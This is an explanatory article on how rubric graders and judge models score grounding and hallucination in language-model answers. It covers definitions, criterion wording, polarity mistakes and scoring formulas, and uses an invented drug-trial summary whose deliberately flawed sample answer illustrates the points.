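# Grounding criteria in rubric-based evaluation of language models: penalising hallucination and unsupported claims

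## What a grounding criterion measures

In rubric-based evaluation, a grader scores a language model's answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The grader can be a person, but in large evaluations it is usually a second language model, which researchers call a judge. A grounding criterion lowers an answer's score for asserting something that its evidence does not support. The common name for such content is hallucination, which researchers have defined in several incompatible ways.

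*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension, such as clarity or accuracy, and an atomic rubric breaks quality into propositions that are each true or false of the answer. Grounding can be scored in more than one of these forms. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, had models rate travel-industry texts from 1, "highly unfaithful", to 5, "highly faithful". According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion is standard among developers who train models on rubric scores.

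### From prompt to total

In an evaluation, the model under test answers a prompt, which is a question or an instruction, sometimes with documents attached. A person or another model has already written criteria for that prompt and given each a weight, positive for something wanted and negative for a behaviour to avoid. The grader reads the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. The total score combines these verdicts with the weights, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

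Papers differ on whether the judge grades criteria separately or together. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that a good impression on one does not affect its verdict on the next. The judge returns MET or UNMET with a sentence or two of explanation, and it can decline to rule when the answer doesn't give it enough information. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge all the criteria for a prompt at once.

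Rao and Callison-Burch tried their software on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. It has 931 criteria, about 14 per question, with weights from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding. The score is the weighted share of those criteria that an answer meets, which researchers call coverage.

### An invented trial report

Suppose a user gives a model a short report on a drug trial and asks for a summary. According to the report, 240 patients took part for 12 weeks. Pain fell 18% on the drug and 11% on placebo. Six patients dropped out, and nobody over 75 enrolled. One model writes Answer A:

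1. 240 patients enrolled.
2. The trial lasted 24 weeks.
3. Pain fell 18% on the drug, against 11% on placebo.
4. That is a gap of seven percentage points.
5. Six patients dropped out.
6. The drug is safe for people over 75.
7. Placebo effects are common in pain trials.
8. The results are encouraging.

Another model writes Answer B, which has only sentences 1 and 3.

The evidence base here, the material a grader checks claims against, is the trial report. In other settings it is a set of cited web pages, the results an agent's tools returned, or general knowledge. The rubric writer has to decide which to use, because a claim with no support in a half-page trial report may be well supported in a textbook.

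### Grounding, factuality, citation and completeness

An answer is grounded if the evidence base supports all of its claims, and factual if its claims are true. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Its benchmark supplies a document of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and instructs the model to answer from that document alone. An answer passes only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support, so a long and otherwise careful response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim. The model may not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

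A true claim can therefore fail a grounding criterion. If the patients came from nine hospitals and the trial report omits this, a summary that mentions the nine hospitals is factual but ungrounded. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found a real case in a one-sentence summary of a BBC article about a London mayoral race. The summary correctly gave the year as 2016, but the year doesn't appear in the article. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If the user asks where they took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true of the world but contradicts the document.

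A grounded claim can also be false. If a typist turned 204 patients into 240 in a source, an answer that repeats 240 is grounded but wrong. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DREAM* with 15 pairs of claims, one correct and one plausible but false, each with a source that supports it. They replaced true claims with false ones, from none of the set up to all of it. An existing score that compares claims with their cited sources stayed the same throughout, while a metric that searched for other evidence fell steadily. The unchanged score follows almost from the definition, since it used only each claim and its source, but it shows that an answer can have a perfect grounding score even when every claim in it is false.

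How often support and truth diverge in ordinary use is an empirical question. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their summarisers added from outside the article was wrong, but those systems long predate current chatbots. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from four chatbot platforms and found that more than 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any page the system had cited or retrieved. Those claims were also rated less factual. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 on the study's factuality score, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. Missing support is therefore some evidence that a claim is false, but far from proof.

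Bang and colleagues point out that grading factuality directly requires an authority outside the system, which can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas a grader can consult the material the model was supposed to use. Someone who asks for a summary of a trial report also wants to know what is in the report. In open-ended research, though, Ben Avraham and colleagues have the stronger argument, because sources go out of date and a judge that cannot search will never notice. Many rubrics do not clearly separate truth from support. One general-purpose item that Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *Eat Your Precision* requires that "every claim is correct and supported", and the claim about nine hospitals would meet only half of that requirement. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured factuality as support in a Wikipedia page, and lists as a limitation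 that a correct claim may be absent from the page.

Papers define "grounding" differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, count a claim as grounded if the supplied context supports it or, where there is no context, if reliable world knowledge does. Under this definition, grounding is the same as factuality when the user supplies no document. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, reserves "grounded" for answers whose key propositions cite law that applies. It classes an answer that accurately reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction as "misgrounded", though most computer scientists would call that answer grounded.

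Correct citation is a separate property that depends on whether the particular source attached to a claim supports it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, audited 4,649 citations that three models had given to real papers and records. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, while 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper (a second judge model put that last figure at 10.6%). Wrong citations showed no detectable association with whether the rest of the answer was grounded, though *OpenBioRQ* does not conclude that the two are independent. A claim can also be grounded without being cited. In the study of chatbot searches, between 14% and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, depending on the platform and set-up, had support in pages that the system had retrieved but never cited. A grader with the full search results would pass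 those claims, even though a reader could not check them from the footnotes alone.

Grounding does not ensure completeness. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. The answer praises wind power as clean and renewable and adds only that there are also challenges, without naming any. The document supports all of this, but the answer is useless. Answer B is a milder case, because its two sentences are accurate but don't mention the dropouts. Jacovi and colleagues have judges first disqualify answers that ignore the request, which lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%. Their benchmark's successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps this rule.

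### Unsupported and contradicted claims

A claim can fail a grounding check in two ways. It is contradicted if the evidence base shows it to be false, and unsupported if the evidence base neither states nor implies it. An unsupported claim may still be true. Paraphrase and fair inference do not count against an answer. Maynez and colleagues excluded both from their definition of hallucination, and later work has mostly done the same.

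Jing and colleagues produced matched examples by having GPT-4o alter real sentences. One original gave the total charge for a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. One altered version changed the charge to 899.50, and another kept the charge but added a comparison to the cost of a new iPhone 14. The changed charge contradicts the customer-service transcript, whereas the iPhone comparison may well be correct but nothing in the transcript supports it.

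Much of the literature calls these intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, but definitions vary, so readers should check which one a paper uses. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic ones misrepresent material in the document, as when a summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, and extrinsic ones add something new, as when another summary renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". By the definitions above, the claim about Khan is merely unsupported, since the article did not settle the point, and "Nigel" is arguably contradicted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the version most people now have in mind. There, intrinsic output contradicts the source (the US regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that, according to the article, it approved), and extrinsic output cannot be verified from the source. Bang and colleagues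 later changed the definitions again. Their intrinsic category covers any output inconsistent with the input, whether contradicted or just unsupported, and their extrinsic category covers output inconsistent with the model's training data, such as a confident description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

A grader told to flag extrinsic hallucinations could therefore do any of three tasks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes more generally that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Plain labels avoid this ambiguity. One of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested sorts sentences into supported, unsupported, contradictory, and those that need no evidence, such as greetings and opinions. In the prompt's example, the context is that apples are red and bananas are yellow. "Apples are red" is supported,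 "Bananas are green" is contradictory, and "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no evidence.

Researchers disagree about whether to penalise an unsupported claim that happens to be true. Maynez and colleagues thought summaries should not be penalised for such claims, because good human summarisers use background knowledge and a correct addition can improve the summary. This defence does not extend to claims that contradict the document. Jacovi and colleagues fail any unsupported addition, even a correct one. Their stricter rule seems right when readers will attribute everything in the summary to the document, as they would with a medical trial, but needlessly harsh for a sports report.

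### Why grounding needs its own criterion

Most criteria are presence-based, meaning that they reward an answer for containing something. One example is "Gives the number of patients who dropped out". An absence-based criterion rewards an answer for not containing something unwanted. "Contains no claim that the trial report does not support" is absence-based, and so is the much narrower "does not call the drug a cure".

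Suppose a rubric for the trial summary consists entirely of presence-based items on enrolment, pain and dropouts, and Answer B gains the sentence "Patients on the drug also slept better." The trial report contains nothing about sleep, but every item would get the same verdict as before, so the score would not change. Ryu and colleagues describe this using recall and precision, two terms from information retrieval. Coverage behaves like recall, the share of the wanted content that is present. It doesn't measure precision, which they define as the share of the answer that is both necessary and correct, so it penalises a falsehood only if some criterion happens to be about it.

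Few rubric criteria check that something is absent from a response, as grounding criteria do. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items written for 500 prompts in RubricHub, a large collection that developers use for training. Presence-based items carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based items 8.6%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Grounding's share must be smaller than these absence-based figures, because they also include checks on truth and bans on particular content.

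Mahmoud and colleagues explain the imbalance by what a rubric author can list in advance. An author can list the facts, entities and disclaimers that a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading, overconfident or subtly false. An item about the length of the trial, for example, will not catch the remark about sleep. A grounding criterion avoids this problem because it applies to every claim in the answer, including those no author foresaw. This also makes it harder to grade than the other items. A grader checking whether a summary mentions the dropouts can stop on finding the mention, but a grader checking grounding has to identify every claim in the answer and compare each one with the evidence.

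## Writing the criterion

The wording of the criterion strongly affects how much of that checking a grader can do and whether two graders do it alike. A criterion such as "The answer is well grounded" leaves each grader to decide what counts as evidence and which statements need it. Two careful graders could then score Answer A differently even if they agree on every fact about the trial.

### The evidence base and its exemptions

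The criterion should name the evidence base even when it seems obvious, as it does for the trial summary. If a criterion requires only that claims be "supported", a grader who knows the field may pass sentence 7, about placebo effects, from memory, while a stricter grader will fail it because it isn't in the trial report.

Some evaluations need two evidence bases. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) gives models that can process sound 12,000 questions about audio clips, designed to draw out invented details. For the half about the clip itself, the judge compares the answer with a written description of the audio. For the half about the world outside the clip (the date of a historical event, for example), the judge can also search the web. Each half has its own judge prompt. The judge never hears the audio, so its evidence about the clip is the description, which Soi and colleagues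 acknowledge may omit audible details. A model that correctly reports a faint cough could therefore fail. The trial summary could likewise fail for a correct detail if the model had the full report and the grader had only an abstract.

The next choice is what to exempt. Under the criterion "every statement must appear in the trial report", five of Answer A's eight sentences fail. The two that give the wrong length and make the safety claim should fail. The other three are a subtraction, a piece of background and an opinion, and they would pass if the criterion exempted simple inference, common knowledge and opinion.

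Each exemption needs a limit, though. Subtracting 11 from 18 is a safe inference, but "the gap proves that the drug works" is one the report does not support. Calling the figures "encouraging" is an acceptable judgement because the reader can see them, but "good enough for approval" depends on facts about regulators that are not in the report. Common knowledge is probably the hardest of the three to limit, because a grader can mistake a plausible falsehood for it.

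The judge prompt in MISHAP-Bench has a usable rule for this. The judge accepts general knowledge that the answer presents as general, such as the typical pitch range of a kind of sound. It rejects a measurement of this recording that nobody could have obtained from the clip, even if the answer adds "approximately". Applied to the trial, the rule would accept "placebo effects are common in pain trials" and reject "the placebo effect in this trial was stronger in women".

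The criterion also needs a rule for hedged claims. Soi and colleagues let a model guess who made a recording if it labels the guess, since nobody could do better from the audio alone. But they count a specific answer that is wrong as an error even if the model adds "likely". For a medical summary, the stricter treatment seems right for all hedged claims. The trial enrolled nobody over 75, and "The drug is probably safe for people over 75" could lead a patient to the same decision as the unhedged version.

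### Specific and general prohibitions

An author can forbid one claim ("states that the trial lasted 24 weeks") or a whole class of claims ("makes any claim that the trial report does not support"). The first is easy to judge because the grader looks for only one statement. It catches sentence 2 of Answer A but misses sentence 6, and it would also miss an answer that gave the length as 20 weeks. A slightly wider wording, "gives the trial's length as anything other than 12 weeks", catches every wrong length and is almost as easy to apply.

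A presence-based item can penalise some false claims, but it doesn't distinguish them from omissions. "States that the trial lasted 12 weeks" fails both an answer that gives 24 and Answer B, which doesn't give the length. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates long research reports, separates these cases by letting the judge mark a wanted point as addressed, partially addressed, not addressed or contradicted. However, it scores the last two at zero, so it penalises a false statement no more than an omission.

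Specific prohibitions work only for errors that somebody foresaw, but rubric writers can foresee more errors if they first watch models fail. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, collected 100 questions about professional documents such as leases, datasheets and insurance policies. They kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious error on it. Experts then wrote the rubric, which lists the facts an answer must contain, the phrasings that count as equivalent and the claims the answer must not make.

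One question was about drilling holes in titanium alloy pipe. The attached document advises against brad-point bits, but every model recommended them, so a criterion prohibiting that recommendation would catch this error in every model's response. On another question, about the cost of an employee benefit, one model read the wrong band of the table, while a second found the right band but reported numbers that are not in it. A criterion prohibiting the first error would miss the second.

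The choice of verb also matters when a criterion prohibits a specific claim. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria to grade the answers. One question asks how to defend a client in New Hampshire against a wiretapping charge, and its rubric takes points from any answer that "mentions State v. Gerring". Read literally, that would penalise an answer for warning that the case does not apply. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, tell their judge to distinguish endorsing a claim from quoting and rejecting it. A criterion can make the same distinction by using "states" or "claims" instead of "mentions", so that an answer saying "12 weeks, not 24" is not penalised for including the wrong figure, 24.

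A general prohibition doesn't require the rubric's writer to foresee particular errors, but the grader has to check the whole answer and give one verdict, which can be wrong if the grader overlooks a single sentence. The risk grows with the length of the answer. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial research tools, and the reports from Google's averaged about 7,500 words. Requiring the grader to quote any offending sentence helps somewhat, because a second person can then check the charge quickly, but it doesn't reveal sentences the grader overlooked.

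Some evidence suggests that general items make a poor rubric by themselves. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubric scores and got worse results with a fixed list of generic items, such as "response contains correct information", than with items written for each prompt. They attribute this to the prompt-specific requirements and common errors that generic items miss. Because they compared whole rubrics, their result doesn't count against adding one general grounding item to a specific list. A sensible default seems to be to combine specific prohibitions for the few errors that would do most harm with a general one for the rest.

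### What the grader sees

Akyürek and colleagues require every criterion to be self-contained, with all the information needed to score a response. Gunjal and colleagues ask for much the same. *Thomson* sets a looser standard, under which a professional in the same field who is new to the narrow topic should be able to score reports correctly from the rubric.

Garre and colleagues take self-containment furthest. They give the judge the answer and one criterion at a time, without the PDF or the expert's reference answer. They withhold the reference answer so that it cannot anchor the judge's verdict.

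This works well for specific prohibitions. Anyone can tell whether an answer recommends brad-point bits by reading it. The hard part is establishing that the document advises against them, and an expert does that once, while writing the rubric. The judge doesn't have to find a footnote in a long scan, so a weaker, cheaper judge may be good enough.

A judge also cannot check a general prohibition without the source. Suppose it has Answer A and the item "makes any claim that the trial report does not support", but not the trial report. It might flag the safety claim, which sounds like an overstatement, but it could not tell that 24 weeks is wrong, because 24 weeks is as ordinary a trial length as 12. It would be measuring plausibility, so it would tend to miss fluent inventions, which tend to be plausible.

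GDP.pdf's list of capabilities defines grounding as every asserted fact being checkable against the PDF, with nothing supplied from prior knowledge. However, the judge can test only the claims that the rubric lists, so an answer could satisfy every item and still contain an invention that no expert anticipated. Garre and colleagues checked the failures they discuss by hand against the source documents, but this would not have caught inventions in answers that passed.

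The problem also arises in rubrics for open-ended research. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built from questions that users put to Perplexity's research tool, gives "includes unsupported claims" as an example of a negative criterion. Wu and colleagues reused the benchmark's rubrics to grade models without search access, and their judge saw only the question, the answer and the criteria. Without sources, a judge could interpret "unsupported" only as "offered without visible backing" or "contrary to what I remember", neither of which measures grounding.

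A careless judge prompt can make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to rely only on what is explicitly present in "the document", meaning the model's answer. This suits their items, which mostly ask whether the answer covers something. But if the same prompt were used with a general grounding item, the judge would check the answer against itself.

A criterion that refers to evidence has to come with that evidence. The author can paste a half-page trial report into the item, which makes even a general prohibition self-contained. For a long contract or a set of web pages, the grader needs the material as a separate input.

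### Polarity

A criterion that prohibits a fault can describe either the fault or its absence. Sharma and colleagues describe the fault and give it a negative weight, so an answer that satisfies the criterion loses points. Akyürek and colleagues do the same, and require every item to check for the presence of something, good or bad. Gunjal and colleagues instead describe the fault's absence in the items they label "Pitfall". Their example, "The response avoids misinformation", has a positive weight of 0.9, so an answer without misinformation gains points.

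Either convention works as long as the two are not mixed. The table applies three versions of one prohibition to the two trial summaries, with an arbitrary weight of 5.

| Wording | Weight | Answer A (states 24 weeks) | Answer B (gives no length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "States that the trial lasted 24 weeks" | −5 | Met: loses 5 | Not met: no change |
| "Does not state that the trial lasted 24 weeks" | +5 | Not met: gains nothing | Met: gains 5 |
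| "Does not state that the trial lasted 24 weeks" | −5 | Not met: no change | Met: loses 5 |

The last version is backwards, because it deducts points from Answer B for avoiding the error and none from Answer A for making it. This mistake is easy to make with pitfall items, because the label names a fault but the sentence under it describes good behaviour. A developer who borrowed the items from Gunjal and colleagues and assumed that pitfalls carry negative weights, as faults do in the other two benchmarks, would deduct points from every answer that avoided misinformation.

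Criteria that begin with "does not mention" are especially easy to get wrong. With a negative weight, "Pitfall: does not mention the six dropouts" works as intended, because it penalises answers that omit them. "Pitfall: does not mention a cure", with the same weight, penalises every answer that sensibly leaves cures out, when the fault would be mentioning one. The two items have the same grammar and sign, so only a reader who knows the trial can tell which one is wrong.

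Judges can also get the direction of an item wrong. In the prompt from Sharma and colleagues, "Satisfied" means that all required elements are "present, well-developed, and appropriately detailed", and "Not Satisfied" covers elements that are missing or incorrect. Suppose a penalty item is "States that the drug is safe for people over 75". If the answer states this, the judge should return "Satisfied". But because the claim is incorrect, a judge that applied the definitions literally could return "Not Satisfied" and cancel the penalty. The prompt includes the item's weight, which may prevent some of these errors. Sharma and colleagues do not report how often they occur.

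The same benchmark has a middle verdict, "Partially Satisfied", which applies half the weight. For a yes-or-no version, Sharma and colleagues count partial verdicts as "Not Satisfied". This is stricter for wanted content, which loses its half credit, but more lenient for faults. A partially satisfied item weighted −4 would deduct two points under the three-way scheme and nothing under the yes-or-no version.

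It is usually better for a criterion to describe the fault than its absence. The grader can then look for an unsupported claim and quote it, rather than work out whether "contains no unsupported claims" is false. But the scoring method can rule this out. Garre and colleagues score each answer by the unweighted share of criteria it passes, so a criterion about a forbidden claim has to pass when the claim is absent.

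A simple test will expose a reversed item, whatever the convention. Garre and colleagues require the reference answer to pass its own rubric and a deliberately bad answer to fail on the criterion the question was built around. The reversed item in the table would fail both checks.

### One fault per item, one charge per fault

Akyürek and colleagues also require items to be atomic, meaning that each tests exactly one aspect of the response. "Gives the wrong length or makes an unsupported safety claim" breaks this rule. Answer A makes both errors, so correcting only the length would not change its score. The rule is hard to follow, even for people who endorse it. One item in a sample finance rubric from the same benchmark requires an answer to state all four steps in a list, so an answer that states three gets no credit.

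A general grounding item tests one property, but of many claims at once, so it is atomic only in a loose sense. This matters most for severity. The professionals who wrote Akyürek and colleagues' criteria first chose one of six levels for each item and only then a number within it, a procedure meant to make weights less noisy:

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it the response fails to address the prompt |
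| Important | +4 to +7 | Adds real depth, accuracy or completeness |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Optional improvement |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor issue or irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Significant error, such as an incorrect fact, in a response that remains generally valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Error that makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

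On this scale, the wrong trial length is detrimental. The claim that the drug is safe for people over 75 is arguably critically detrimental, because somebody could act on it. A single general item would give both the same weight, which is a good reason to give the safety claim its own item.

But separate items can penalise one error several times. Suppose a rubric rewards "states that the trial lasted 12 weeks", penalises "gives any other length" and also penalises "makes any claim that the report does not support". Sentence 2 of Answer A misses the reward and receives both penalties. Akyürek and colleagues forbid redundant criteria so that a model is not penalised twice for the same mistake. In this example, the general item needs a clause that excludes whatever the specific items already cover.

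A criterion also needs a rule for repeated errors, at least where the grader counts errors. A long report might give the wrong length for the trial in its introduction, a table and its conclusion. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which checks the citations in research reports, has a judge merge statements that cite the same page for exactly the same fact, and counts them once. As described, the merging works page by page, so a fact with two different citations would still count twice. Errors that follow from other errors are harder to count. If an answer gives the wrong length and then calls the trial "a six-month study" on that basis, it arguably contains one mistake and a correct inference from it.

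Sorting criteria into categories doesn't by itself prevent a rubric from penalising the same error twice. Wu and colleagues count 3,934 criteria in the *DRACO* rubrics for 100 tasks, of which 2,048 cover factual accuracy, 855 breadth and depth of analysis, 556 presentation and 475 citation. A response that gives an invented statistic with an invented reference could lose points under both accuracy and citation, and also under presentation if those criteria penalise overstatement.

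The category names can also mislead an author looking for the grounding checks. Accuracy makes up 52% of the criteria, but on average only 0.4 of its 20.5 items per task are negative. Nearly all the rest name a fact the answer should state. Negative items are most common under presentation, where they make up about a third of the items.

### Revising the wording against human labels

Writers rarely see how graders will misread a criterion until graders use it. In MISHAP-Bench, every question has its own criterion in a fixed form: "Hallucinated if …. Grounded if …." A language model drafted the criteria from the question and the audio description. Soi and colleagues had seven graduate researchers label 1,000 answers by hand. They then ran the judge on labelled answers, read the cases where it disagreed with the human labels, and revised the formulation.

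They illustrate the process with a clip of solo piano and a question about which violin technique the player uses. A draft criterion might count an answer as grounded only if it corrects the false premise. It would fail "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip", which a person would accept because it invents nothing. The revised wording accepts either a correction or an admission of uncertainty, and still forbids made-up details about a violin. A criterion for the trial summary could be too strict in the same way if it required an explicit warning about people over 75 when saying nothing about them would have been harmless.

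Soi and colleagues compared three versions of the criterion by measuring agreement between the judge and people with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.722 for the first version, 0.781 for the second and 0.797 for the third, and raw agreement rose from 86.4% to 90.1%. The final figures apparently come from the same labelled answers that guided the revisions, so agreement on new answers would probably be somewhat lower.

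Longer criteria are not necessarily better. Sharma and colleagues tested two changes to their human-written criteria, measuring agreement with people on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding short examples in brackets raised agreement slightly, for instance from 0.733 to 0.760 on reports from Google's tool. When a language model expanded the criteria, agreement on the same reports fell from 0.760 to 0.564. The model was told to write a single sentence of around 100 words and encouraged to add facts and definitions, so the result is strong evidence against padding but weaker evidence against using a model to draft criteria. *DRACO*'s experts drafted their rubrics with a model's help, spending 45 to 60 minutes on each before a second expert reviewed it.

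Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review each criterion, and the experts judged 93.9% of them to be well constructed, accurate and relevant. *DRACO* sent a rubric back to its author if Perplexity's own system scored above 90% on it, which happened for about 45% of tasks. This tests difficulty, so a criterion that is scored backwards would help a rubric pass by lowering the score of a good answer.

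### A poor criterion and a better one

A hurried author might write this for the trial summary:

> Pitfall: does not include inaccurate or unsupported information and is suitably cautious. Weight: −5.

The criterion names no evidence base, lists no exemptions and combines truth, support and tone in one verdict. Its sign is also backwards, so a literal grader would take five points from Answer B, which meets the description, and none from Answer A, which doesn't.

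A better rubric has two specific prohibitions, "gives the trial's length as anything other than 12 weeks" (−4) and "claims that the drug is safe for people over 75" (−8). The general item then reads:

> The answer makes a claim about this trial or this drug, hedged or not, that the attached trial report neither states nor implies. Do not count arithmetic on the report's figures, general background, opinions about the reported results, or claims that the answer quotes in order to reject. Do not count claims about the trial's length or about safety in patients over 75, which other items cover. If the criterion is met, quote each offending sentence. Weight: −5.

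Answer A now loses points once each for sentences 2 and 6, but not for its subtraction, background remark or opinion. Answer B loses no points. If the sentence about better sleep were added to Answer B, only the general item would penalise it. That item would still deduct five points whether an answer contained one invented finding or ten, and rewording the item alone won't settle whether the deduction should be the same.

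## Weighting the penalty and combining it with the rest of the score

After a grader has judged every criterion, a formula combines the judgments into a score. The formula determines how much an invented claim lowers the score relative to how much correct content raises it, and the formulas in use give quite different results.

To keep the arithmetic short, this section uses a simpler rubric for the trial summary, with one penalty for all ungrounded claims.

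| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the pain result for drug and placebo | +5 | Met | Met |
| Gives the number enrolled | +3 | Met | Met |
| Gives the number of dropouts | +2 | Met | Not met |
| Gives the correct duration | +2 | Not met | Not met |
| Makes any unsupported or contradicted claim | −6 | Met | Not met |

Answer A earns 10 points and loses 6, for a total of 4. Answer B earns 8 and loses nothing.

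### Dividing by the positive weights

One common formula divides the total by what a perfect answer would earn:

> score = (points earned − points deducted) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Answer A scores 4/12, or 0.33, and Answer B scores 8/12, or 0.67. Without the penalty A would have won, by 0.83 to 0.67.

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, uses this formula in BigLaw Bench, its test of legal tasks such as drafting board resolutions. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) argues that hallucinations should get negative points because people must spend effort correcting them, which makes otherwise complete work less useful. Harvey interprets the score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model has completed. Sharma and colleagues apply the same formula to research reports. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, applies it to their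 benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts.

The denominator has to leave out the negative weights. If it included all five weights, it would be 12 − 6 = 6, and Answer B would score 133%.

The formula also depends on the judge applying the penalty in the right direction. If a judge reversed its verdict on the last criterion for both answers, A would score 10/12 and B 2/12. To prevent this, *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) tells the judge that a negative criterion is satisfied when the undesirable behaviour is present, regardless of the document's overall quality.

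Scores can fall below zero. An answer that says only "The drug is safe for people over 75" gets −6/12, or −0.50. Adding the enrolment figure raises the score to −0.25, and a blank answer gets 0. Some evaluations clip negative scores to zero, which gives all three answers 0. The fabricated claim then scores no worse than a blank answer, and a developer who had moved a model from the first answer to the second would see no improvement.

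The result depends on when scores are clipped. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all prompts and clip only the average. If a model writes an answer like B for half its prompts and the bare safety claim for the other half, its average is (0.67 − 0.50)/2, or 0.08. If the evaluator clipped each answer's score before averaging, the average would be 0.33, and the inventions would lower it no more than blank answers would.

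### Crediting the faults an answer avoids

Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that cannot go below zero. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and also the weight, with the minus sign dropped, of each fault it avoids:

> score = (positive points earned + penalty points avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

The denominator is now 12 + 6 = 18. Answer A gets 10/18 and Answer B gets (8 + 6)/18.

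| Answer | Positive weights only | Same, clipped at zero | Avoided faults credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Answer A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Blank | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Enrolment and the safety claim | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| The safety claim alone | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The formula in the last column gives the bad answers different scores, but it also gives a blank page 0.33, because a blank page contains no unsupported claims. A heavier penalty would raise that score further. At −24 instead of −6, it would be 24/36, or 0.67. A score of 0.33 can therefore describe Answer A under one formula and a blank page under another, so a published score means little without its formula.

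Akyürek and colleagues report a "min-normalised" score alongside their main one. It subtracts the lowest possible total from both the answer's total and the highest possible total, then divides the first result by the second. For Answer A this gives (4 + 6)/(12 + 6), which is again 10/18. The two formulas are algebraically the same, although the papers present them differently.

They give several reasons for adding the min-normalised score. First, their benchmark also reports scores by category, such as legal accuracy, and for some prompts every criterion in a category is negative, so the first formula would divide by zero. Second, rubrics differ in how many penalties they contain, and each extra penalty lowers the raw average even if the answers stay the same. Third, the first formula depends on how a criterion is worded. If the last criterion is rewritten as "makes no unsupported or contradicted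 claim" and weighted +6, Answer A's score under the first formula rises from 0.33 to 0.56, though the answer and the standard are unchanged. The min-normalised score is 0.56 with either wording.

For a single prompt, both formulas rank answers identically, because one is a shifted and compressed version of the other. But their averages over several prompts can rank models differently. Suppose model X beats model Y by 4 points on the trial summary, and Y beats X by 3 points on another prompt that also offers 12 positive points but has no penalties. Under the first formula, X leads by 0.33 on the trial summary and trails by 0.25 on the other prompt, so X wins overall. Under the second, X's lead on the trial summary shrinks to 0.22 while Y's lead on the other prompt stays at 0.25, so Y wins overall.

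For an evaluation that people will read, the first formula, unclipped, seems better, because a score of zero means that the user would have done as well with no answer. The second is convenient when software needs a number between 0 and 1, as in training. Mahmoud and colleagues use it as a training reward, but every weight in their datasets was positive, so the credit for avoided faults never applied.

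### One charge or one per claim

The −6 applies once per answer. Answer A incurs it for the wrong duration, so the safety claim doesn't lower the score any further. A flat penalty also doesn't discourage a model from guessing after its first mistake. If the model behind Answer A had been unsure how many patients dropped out, a guess could have gained it two points with no risk of losing any.

Deducting six points for each bad claim removes this problem. Answer A would then total 10 − 12 = −2, for a score of −0.17. Deleting the safety claim would bring the score back to 0.33, whereas under the flat penalty that deletion alone would not change the score.

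A penalty for each bad claim hurts long answers more. Suppose 95% of a model's claims are sound however much it writes, and each bad claim loses six points. A five-claim answer contains an average of 0.25 bad claims and loses 1.5 points. A report with 100 claims contains an average of five and loses 30 points, when the rubric offers only 12. Harvey's reasoning about correction effort supports some of this difference, since five errors take longer to fix than one. But the available points stay fixed as the penalties grow, so the long report gets no credit for most of its 95 sound claims.

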